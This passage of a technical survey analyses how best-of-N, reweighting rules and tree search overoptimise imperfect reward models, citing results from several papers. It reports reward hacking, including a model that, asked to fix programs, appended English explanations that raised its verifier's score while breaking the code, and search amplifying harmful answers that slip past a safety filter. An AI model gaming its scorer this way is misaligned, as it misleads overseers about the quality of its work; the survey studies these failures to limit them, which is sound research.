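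Someone still has to choose N, λ or μ. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, does this from a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the setting at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-N, it solves

∫₀¹ r_true(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

When the top tenth is worthless, the solution is N = 2.6, which rounds to the correct answer of 3. A zero derivative can also mark a minimum, so the result needs checking when there is more than one turning point.

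The main limitation is that calibration needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues say that calibration happens only once, and suggest getting the scores from a language model acting as a judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Any errors in those scores then affect the tuned setting.

The first test of the methods used 60,000 answers to one prompt, with the relation between proxy and true reward reversed among the highest-scoring answers. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-N with the best λ obtained about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were roughly 50 samples. The second test used reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning recovered the peak. In others, the proxy conflicted with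 the true reward from the start, and the best setting was no selection.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what a method can guarantee without access to the true reward. The reward model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's answers. They judge a method by its regret, which is how far its average true reward falls below that of a better distribution q*.

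Their results depend on how well the base model covers q*. The coverage coefficient C measures this. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under q* to its probability under the base model, averaged over answers drawn from q*, so a larger C means poorer coverage. For example, suppose q* is the base model restricted to correct answers. If 32% of the base model's answers are correct, C is 1/0.32, or about 3. If one in a thousand is correct, C is 1,000.

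Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method there is some problem on which the regret is at least ¼ · √C · ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error can be concentrated in rare answers. An ε of 0.1 is compatible with an error of 1 on one answer in a hundred, and if good answers are equally rare, a method that uses only the scores may be unable to distinguish them from the wrongly scored ones.

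Drawing more samples makes best-of-N more likely to have a good answer to choose from, and the regret from missing one falls roughly as C/N. But best-of-N can also make an answer up to N times as likely as it is under the base model, so the regret from reward errors can grow as √N · ε. At the best N, the regret bound is of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), which for small ε is much larger than √C · ε. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N's regret is this large whatever N is.

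These bounds describe how regret scales and omit constant factors, so they don't predict the regret of a particular system. In the example with a worthless top tenth, ε is 0.30, and the error term passes 1 at twelve samples, where the bound no longer limits the regret. The bounds improve if q* never greatly raises the probability of any single answer. For example, when answers are either right or wrong, q* raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the theoretical limit.

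To do better in general, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the χ² divergence, ½ · E_p[(q/p − 1)²], where p is the base model's distribution. The best distribution is then

q(y) = p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β),

where the cut-off c makes the probabilities sum to one. Above the cut-off, an answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as it was. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the factor can reach almost 22,000. Huang and colleagues describe the straight-line rule as pessimistic because it limits how much a high but doubtful score can count.

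Their algorithm estimates c from N samples, accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. If β is well chosen, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but the ideal β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. For any fixed β, the true reward also has a guaranteed floor that more samples can't lower, though it can still decline towards that floor.

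With a worthless top tenth, the best result each rule can achieve, with unlimited samples for the two reweighting rules, is:

| Rule, with its ideal setting | Mean true reward |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.405 |
| Exponential weights (KL penalty) | 0.460 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 0.466 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.492 |
| Straight-line weights (χ² penalty) | 0.514 |

Best-of-Poisson does worse here than plain best-of-3, even though it obtains close to the most proxy reward possible for a given KL divergence. Doing well by that measure doesn't ensure high true reward when the proxy is faulty. The gains from changing the rule are also small compared with the loss from a bad setting such as best-of-30, which scores 0.037.

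Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic algorithm on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with the base model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward models, best-of-N did as well as the pessimistic algorithm or slightly better on GSM8K. With one of them, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the pessimistic results used the best β found. The theory also predicts a small difference here, because all the questions had right-or-wrong answers.

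### Errors with heavy tails

The case of the worthless top tenth depends on errors clustering at the top of the scale. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that errors unrelated to quality can also spoil the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and examine whether V or X usually accounts for a very high U.

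The effect of maximising an imperfect reward depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose that errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed, while quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error exceeds 5 in 0.8% of answers, but quality exceeds 5 in only about three answers in ten million. Nearly every answer that scores far above 5 therefore does so because of a large error.

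Kwa and colleagues consider a search that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, much as best-of-N does when N is large. They assume that error and quality are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with quality's, the average true reward of the kept answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average true reward rises without limit. Normally distributed errors fall into this second case, which is why the true reward kept rising between 16 and 64 samples in the earlier example.

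A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. A policy could behave like the base model 99.999% of the time and otherwise return an answer that scores above a million. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, its KL divergence would be about 0.0003, and its true reward would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, with arbitrarily large gains and arbitrarily small divergence, but they don't claim that training would necessarily find one. Such policies can't exist if the reward has an upper limit.

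Real reward models looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues tested them on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence to about 13 but the average reward by less than 0.03. These results make heavy-tailed errors in those models less likely, but they don't show that a search is safe, because the theorem about light tails also requires independent errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems to fail in practice.

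### Choosing the amount of caution for each question

No fixed setting will suit every question, so *Best-of-Tails* chooses between exponential and linear weights for each prompt, according to how the proxy scores are distributed near the top. It scales the scores from 0 to 1 and assumes that about g^(1/κ) of the answers score within g of the maximum. With κ = 4, 32% of answers score above 0.99. With κ = 0.25, only one in a hundred million does. *Best-of-Tails* uses "heavy tail" to mean a large κ, where many answers score close to the maximum, while Kwa and colleagues use the term for rare, enormous errors.

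When κ is large, picking the highest-scoring answer adds little proxy reward, so moving far from the base model gains little. When κ is small, high-scoring answers are rare, and finding one takes strong selection. *Best-of-Tails* supports this reasoning by comparing upper bounds on the regret of the two rules. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee lower regret, so the comparison supports the method but doesn't prove that it chooses correctly.

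The algorithm estimates κ from roughly the √N highest scores. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and gives each answer the weight [1 + (α−1) · r/λ]^(1/(α−1)). As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they follow a straight line. The constant κ₀ marks the midpoint between the two, and the experiments on questions with checkable answers used the median κ of all the prompts.

Those experiments used three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples on three sets of questions. Best-of-N and its soft version typically became more accurate at first and then less accurate. The straight-line rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule also avoided the decline, and its peak accuracy was higher than the straight-line rule's.

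*Best-of-Tails* warns that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. κ also depends on how the scores are converted to the 0-to-1 scale. A Bradley-Terry score has no natural maximum, and if the scores were converted to percentiles, every prompt would have κ = 1. The rule may therefore respond partly to how a reward model spaces its scores, which need not indicate how reliable they are.

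### Mistakes that pass a safety filter

Many systems use an imperfect safety filter to reject some answers and an imperfect reward model to rank the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* shows that the reward model can amplify the filter's mistakes. If a harmful answer passes the filter and has a higher reward than any safe answer, best-of-N returns it whenever it is sampled. This can happen even when the filter's average error is very low. If harmful answers like this make up 0.1% of the base model's output, best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time and best-of-3,000 does so 95% of the time.

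Search can favour harmful answers even when their average reward is no higher than that of safe answers. In a simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The harmful answers had lower true rewards, but the errors in their proxy rewards had five times the spread. With one sample, 2.3% of the accepted answers were harmful, but with 8,192 samples, the search returned a harmful answer 99.96% of the time.

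Language models showed a much smaller effect, which depended on the reward model. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard, and judged safety with a separate classifier. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. Both runs used the same answers and filter, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers.

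Limiting the selection pressure limits this amplification. If a share κ′ of the accepted answers is harmful and the final distribution has a coverage coefficient C relative to them, the harmful share after selection can't exceed

κ′ + √( (C−1) · κ′ · (1−κ′) ).

With κ′ = 1% and C = 2, the ceiling is about 11%, however many samples the system draws. But caution is a disadvantage when the reward model ranks safe answers higher. With Skywork and 256 samples, a cautious rule based on the χ² divergence returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

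The theorems about safety filters, like those about best-of-N, assume independent complete answers. Stepwise search can apply much more pressure for the same amount of text. Choosing the best of four candidates at each of ten steps produces as much text as four complete answers. Best-of-4 can multiply an answer's probability by at most 4, but the stepwise search can multiply it by up to 4^10, about a million. Its KL divergence can reach 6.4, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. *Safety Hacking* suggests that tree search may amplify errors more strongly than independent sampling, but doesn't test this. If the step scores are accurate, the extra pressure would improve the answers, so we can't tell from theory alone whether the stepwise search will do better or worse.

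### How this differs from reward hacking in training

Reinforcement learning and search both favour outputs whose scores are too high. With a KL penalty, they have the same target distribution, so an error in the reward shifts that distribution equally for both. Some remedies also carry over. For example, Huang and colleagues adapted their χ² penalty from an earlier training method with similar guarantees.

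Best-of-N and training differ in how far they can move from the base model. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely. The policy in the heavy-tail example gives a probability of one in 100,000 to answers that the base model produces once in 10^18 samples, so best-of-N would need at least 10^13 samples per question to match it. Training can build up such a change over many updates. This is consistent with Lambert's observation that reinforcement learning usually produces larger KL divergences than best-of-N, which needs about 60,000 samples to reach a divergence of 10. The limit is weaker for methods that also use the reward to guide the generation of new text, such as Lin and Zhang's nudging tokens.

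Search also leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a reward model turns out to be faulty, the developer can replace it, or reduce N for some kinds of question, and the change takes effect with the next answer. If the model has already been trained with the faulty reward model, the developer has to retrain it or return to an earlier version. But a trained model needs only one sample per answer, while search needs multiple samples every time.

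Developers often combine search with training. Huang and colleagues note that best-of-N is widely used to produce training data for leading models, and *Best-of-Tails* suggests training a model to imitate its adaptive rule so that the model no longer needs many samples. An answer selected because of an error in its score can then become a training example and affect the model's weights after the search ends.

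## Experiments in which the true reward is known

An experimenter who knows the true reward can hide it from the search, which uses a proxy instead, and then check the true reward of whatever the search chose. Some experiments strengthen the search with the proxy fixed, while others change the proxy's accuracy with the search fixed.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They instead took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then maximised each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning,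 and tracked the gold reward.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and R the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly speaking, α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-N also passed a real test. They settled on it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held at 60,000.

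For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.45 when d = 1.5, which takes about 25 samples. It falls back to zero by d = 3, or about 22,000 samples. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 22,000 samples. On a curve of this shape, a moderate improvement in the reward model allows much more search before the gain starts to fall.

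β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly following the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Enlarging the base model made less difference. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from search than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

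With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked and declined at a much higher KL divergence than with best-of-N, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation. KL counts every change in the model's output, including changes unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model learns to begin each answer with a greeting that the base model uses once in 1,000 answers. That alone gives a divergence of 6.9, as much as choosing the best of 2,700 samples, and the answers may be no better or worse. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

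They also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its only benefit was to stop training earlier. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in gold reward, because with such errors the true reward keeps rising, as in the winner's-curse example. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features the proxy rewards, such as length, no longer track quality. This is their interpretation of β, and the experiment did not test it separately.

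The averages hide a lot of variation between questions. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy chose these answers:

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
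| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer with ten samples but moved away from it as the number of samples grew. But the gold model rates the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's own standard the search had recovered by 30,000 samples. The fitted curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model. They don't measure how far it departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models, so any error they shared counted as true reward, which would make the search look safer than it was.

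In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew very slowly, in line with √(log M). On that curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Finding the peak also required the gold reward, which a real user wouldn't have.

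The rise and fall also appears when the reward is not a learned preference score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on medical questions with rewards based on rubrics (written lists of criteria). An independent gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy climbed to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so these data don't establish which formula is better.

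### Verifiers with a chosen error rate

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) used answer keys as the true reward and controlled the verifier's accuracy directly. The base model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote SQL database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset. It also wrote short Python programs to solve 500 GSM8K problems.

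To build a verifier with accuracy τ, Chen and colleagues started with an oracle that compares a program's output with the correct output and returns a score s between 0 and 1. The verifier returns s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. If scores are either 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, a verifier with τ = 0.9 ranks a correct program above a wrong one 90% of the time.

They gave this verifier to three methods. Re-ranking is best-of-N with five samples. Iterative correction picks the best of five programs, has the base model revise it, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. Tree search builds a program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It extends the highest-scoring partial program, has the base model complete each proposed extension, and gives each extension the score of its best completion.

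Re-ranking improved steadily as the verifier became more accurate. Tree search was the worst of the three methods at every accuracy up to 80%, then improved sharply and began to overtake the others at about 90%. Iterative correction was mostly indistinguishable from re-ranking until the verifier was perfect. On the SQL tasks, the verifier had to be about 80% accurate before all three methods beat greedy decoding, which uses no verifier.

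Verifier errors harm tree search more than re-ranking because tree search scores completions at every step, and one false high score can send it down the wrong branch. Re-ranking scores five programs only once. Judging each extension by its highest-scoring completion makes tree search more vulnerable. Suppose an extension cannot lead to a correct program, so all five of its completions are wrong. If the verifier reverses 10% of its scores, the probability that at least one completion looks correct is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the extension then appears as good as a correct one. The probability is 67% if 20% of scores are reversed, but only 5% if 1% are. This is one reason tree search improves sharply at high verifier accuracy instead of improving steadily as accuracy rises.

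Even with a perfect verifier, tree search was not always the best choice. On Bird, it solved 29.3% of the tasks, compared with 32.7% for iterative correction and 27.0% for re-ranking, though neither difference from tree search was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found that in 12 of the 25 tasks that iterative correction solved and tree search didn't, tree search had picked the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. Such ties tend to happen early on, when no completion is correct yet and even an oracle scores them all at zero. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods in these simulations, mainly because it generated so many completions.

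#### From artificial errors to real ones

Reversing scores at random produces errors unrelated to the program's content. A real verifier tends to make the same mistake about similar programs, so a search can find a group of overrated ones. Scoring the same program several times also largely cancels out random errors, but not systematic ones. The 90% figure therefore can't serve as a general threshold for real verifiers. It also came from one base model and three datasets.

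Chen and colleagues then tested language models as verifiers, scoring each program by the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct. The models were inaccurate at first. CodeLlama-13B picked the correct program in only 49.4% of pairs on Bird, which is about chance. In half of the 50 misjudged pairs the researchers inspected, it had given the higher score to a query that would not run.

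Chen and colleagues gave a score of zero to any program that failed to run and showed the verifier the output of the rest. This raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy by 30.2 points on Bird, to 79.6%, and by 8.4 points on GSM8K, to 70.6%. Nearly all of the gain on Bird came from checking that the query runs. The same check adds little on GSM8K because arithmetic programs usually run even when they are wrong.

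The results on Spider show what better verifiers did for each method. The second column is the share of pairs in which the verifier preferred the correct program, and the last three give the share of tasks solved:

| Verifier | Accuracy on pairs | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, with execution | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
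| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, with execution | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5, with execution | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Oracle | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Greedy decoding solved 62.3%, so with the unaided verifier, all three methods did worse than no search. GPT-3.5 with execution reached 90% accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, but this was evidently not enough for tree search to overtake re-ranking. Those pairs came from re-ranking, whereas tree search writes other programs that the verifier may judge less well. The fine-tuned verifier also produced better results than GPT-3.5, although it was slightly less accurate. With real verifiers, no method was significantly better than re-ranking on any of the three datasets.

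Chen and colleagues examined the 28 Spider tasks that re-ranking solved but tree search didn't when both used the fine-tuned verifier. In 17 of them, the verifier had scored a wrong program above a correct one, and in the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct program. When a wrong partial program received a high score, tree search explored little else. In 15 Spider tasks, iterative correction found the right query but then replaced it with a wrong revision that scored higher.

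One result on GSM8K is a clear example of reward hacking. Iterative correction with CodeLlama-13B as its own verifier solved 10.2% of the problems, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding. When asked to fix a program, the model often copied it and added an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the verifier's score, but it stopped the program from running. Checking whether the program ran and showing the verifier its output raised accuracy to 42.2%.

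These models are from 2023, and stronger ones may reach the required accuracy more easily. GPT-4 picked the correct program in 93.8% of GSM8K pairs without running the programs, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the search experiments because of its cost. They also ran tree search on only 100 GSM8K problems because it was slow.

### Correctness at the top of the ranking

Accuracy over all pairs is an imprecise measure for best-of-N, which mostly returns answers from the top of the ranking. With 64 samples, nearly half of the selected answers come from the highest-scoring 1%. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often those top answers are correct. Their method, which they call tail calibration, takes a fixed pool of answers with known correctness and ranks those for each question by proxy reward. It then averages over questions to get the share of correct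 answers at each rank.

That list of shares determines the result of best-of-N for every N up to the size of the pool. If the pool has K answers to each question and the search draws N of them at random, the answer ranked j from the bottom wins with probability C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take an invented pool of four answers whose shares, from the lowest rank to the highest, are 20%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Best-of-2 returns the top answer half the time, the next one a third of the time and the one below that a sixth of the time, so its accuracy is 41.7%. The full curve is:

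| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 30.0% |

Accuracy falls because the top-ranked answers are worse than those just below them. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve can't change direction more often than the shares do, a safer claim than Khalaf and colleagues' single-peak theorem.

Their warning sign is the tail excess, the share of correct answers near the top minus the share in the whole pool. In a public dataset with 32 answers per question, they used the top four. A negative tail excess means that high-scoring answers are worse than answers picked at random. They tested 13 trained reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code. Of the 65 combinations, only six had a negative tail excess, and all six were on the code task:

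| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For four of the models, any selection made results worse. Those four also ranked pairs worse than chance, so they were inaccurate on code in general, not just on the samples they scored highest.

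To test whether the tail excess predicts harm, Gui and colleagues split each task's questions into two halves. On one half they computed the tail excess and, if it was negative, chose the best limit on N. On the other half they measured whether that limit helped. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total, and a limit clearly helped in nine of them. When one of those nine was compared with one of the others, the tail excess rated the one where a limit helped as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary accuracy on pairs did so 97.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Nine positive cases are too few to show whether the more specialised measure is better. A measure based only on the spread of the scores did worse than chance, at 35.5%, so in this dataset predicting harm depended on knowing which answers were correct.

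For the six bad combinations, acting on the warning by limiting N gained an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. A soft version of best-of-N, tuned on the same labelled answers, gained the same amount.

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and scored them with four reward models. When the models were given the question and answer in the normal format, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount as N grew, and the same was true on GSM8K. When one of the models, Tulu-3 8B, was given the MATH answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, even though the model still lacked the question itself. The version without a placeholder had also presented the answer as if the user had written it, and this unfamiliar format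 may have caused much of the decline.

A tail excess is specific to a combination of reward model, task and base model. On code, Eurus had an excess of +13.0 points for answers by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 for answers by Claude 3 Haiku, so a developer who changes the base model has to measure it again. The calculation also assumes independent complete answers, while a stepwise search produces texts that the pool doesn't contain. A pool also provides no information about values of N larger than the number of answers in it. If a flaw affects only the highest-scoring one in 10,000 answers, flawed answers make up 0.3% of the winners at N = 32, too few to notice, but 86% at N = 20,000.

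## Comparisons of search with plain sampling

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) reports that tree search clearly improves reasoning and that its main bottlenecks are compute and reward quality. Direct comparisons, which run stepwise search and plain sampling on the same problems, have more mixed results that depend heavily on how each study measures success and compute.

### Finding an answer and choosing it

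Pass@N is the right measure when a proof checker or a test suite can recognise a correct answer among the N samples. In other cases the system has to choose one answer to return, and

accuracy of the returned answer = pass@N × share of those problems on which the scorer picks a correct answer.

The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose that 32 independent samples include a correct answer on 90 problems out of 100, and the reward model picks a correct one on 63. A beam search might produce a correct answer on only 75 problems but return one on 66. Sampling would then be ahead by 15 problems with a perfect checker, but the search would be ahead by three with the reward model. The search's 32 solutions branch from a few shared openings, so they tend to be right or wrong together, which makes it easier to choose a correct answer but covers fewer problems.

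In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat pass@N as a diagnostic of the candidate pool and report end-to-end performance separately. They also count finished answers and scorer calls separately, since a method can use few of one and many of the other.

### Beam search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested the limits of verifier-guided search, including search with an OVM, which two of them had helped to introduce. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and trained an OVM and a PRM from each. Beam search kept b partial solutions and generated eight continuations of each at every step. They used pass@N to compare the b finished solutions from beam search with b independent samples.

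With one path, the search was well ahead of sampling, by more than 20 points for the PRM on GSM8K. The lead shrank as the number of paths, b, grew. On GSM8K, sampling was already ahead of the PRM search at 16 paths and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, sampling overtook the OVM search at 4 paths and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table gives the search's lead over sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 5 is the hardest. For the two "unfamiliar" rows, Yu and colleagues left that level out of the training data.

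| Problems | OVM, 1 path | OVM, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

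With 32 paths, search fell furthest behind plain sampling on hard problems, where correct samples are rare and search is supposed to help most. The PRM did worse than the OVM, and Yu and colleagues suspect the cause was its *Math-Shepherd* training labels, which were noisy and sometimes missing.

Comparing methods by the number of finished solutions also favors the search. The search writes eight candidates for every step it keeps, so a search with one path generates about as much text as eight samples. A fair comparison would use best-of-8, but the search was compared with a single sample that no verifier had chosen. The four-path search, which only matched sampling on MATH, would be compared with about 32 samples at equal compute.

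### What the verifier discarded

Yu and colleagues examined why OVM search failed when run with eight paths and 64 candidates per step. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of 4 rollouts from it on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, the search generated a valid partial solution but then discarded all the valid ones it had. In the rest, it failed to generate one.

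This definition of "valid" is loose. On MATH, the first step alone gets 64 × 16 = 1,024 rollouts. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one first step will count as valid, and even a good verifier might have no basis for ranking it above the others. The true share of failures caused by bad judgement is therefore probably lower than 77% to 89%.

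In another test, whose result is harder to explain away, Yu and colleagues replaced keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates with a random draw that favoured high scores to an adjustable degree. At the weakest setting, the draw almost ignores the scores. With scores between 0 and 1, the top candidate is at most 1.1 times as likely to be kept as the bottom one. This draw still kept a valid partial solution more often than the OVM's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on each unfamiliar set. This may be because the eight highest-scoring candidates often repeat the same idea, while a random eight are more varied. The test measured only whether a valid path was kept, and a search that ignored the scores at every step would lose the advantage search has with few paths.

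In another test, the base model finished each partial solution once, and the OVM scored the finished text instead of the fragment. This improved selection by 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 points on the unfamiliar Level 4 problems.

### One returned answer on 23 problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) scored the single answer each method returned. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its companion PRM on 23 problem sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. The last column compares how much text each method generated.

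| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, chosen by the last step's score | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Greedy search, best of 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Greedy search, best of 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |
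| Pass@8 | 79.8% | 1.0 |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they used far more compute. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it can keep returning to short partial solutions. It reached a final answer only 53% of the time, which explains much of its poor result.

One odd result lowers the average for MCTS. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, MCTS scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS also did better on the two hardest sets, the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American competition AIME, where it solved 15 of 60 problems and best-of-8 solved 9. The eight samples contained correct answers to only 13 of the problems, so the search solved some that none of the samples did. These are small numbers,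 however, and MCTS generated almost 11 times as much text overall.

Cinquin and colleagues also tried to maximise the step score more thoroughly. Their method keeps sampling candidates for the next step as long as the expected improvement exceeds a cost c:

E[ max(0, f − m) ] > c,

where m is the best score so far and f is the score of the next sample. If m is 0.80 and the next candidate has a 10% chance of scoring 0.95 and otherwise scores lower, the expected improvement is 0.015. The search continues at a cost of 0.01 and stops at 0.05. This rule would be a good one if the PRM ranked steps by their true value. It reached 71.4% at best, significantly below best-of-8. The simple greedy search didn't improve either when it chose from 20 candidates instead of 6.

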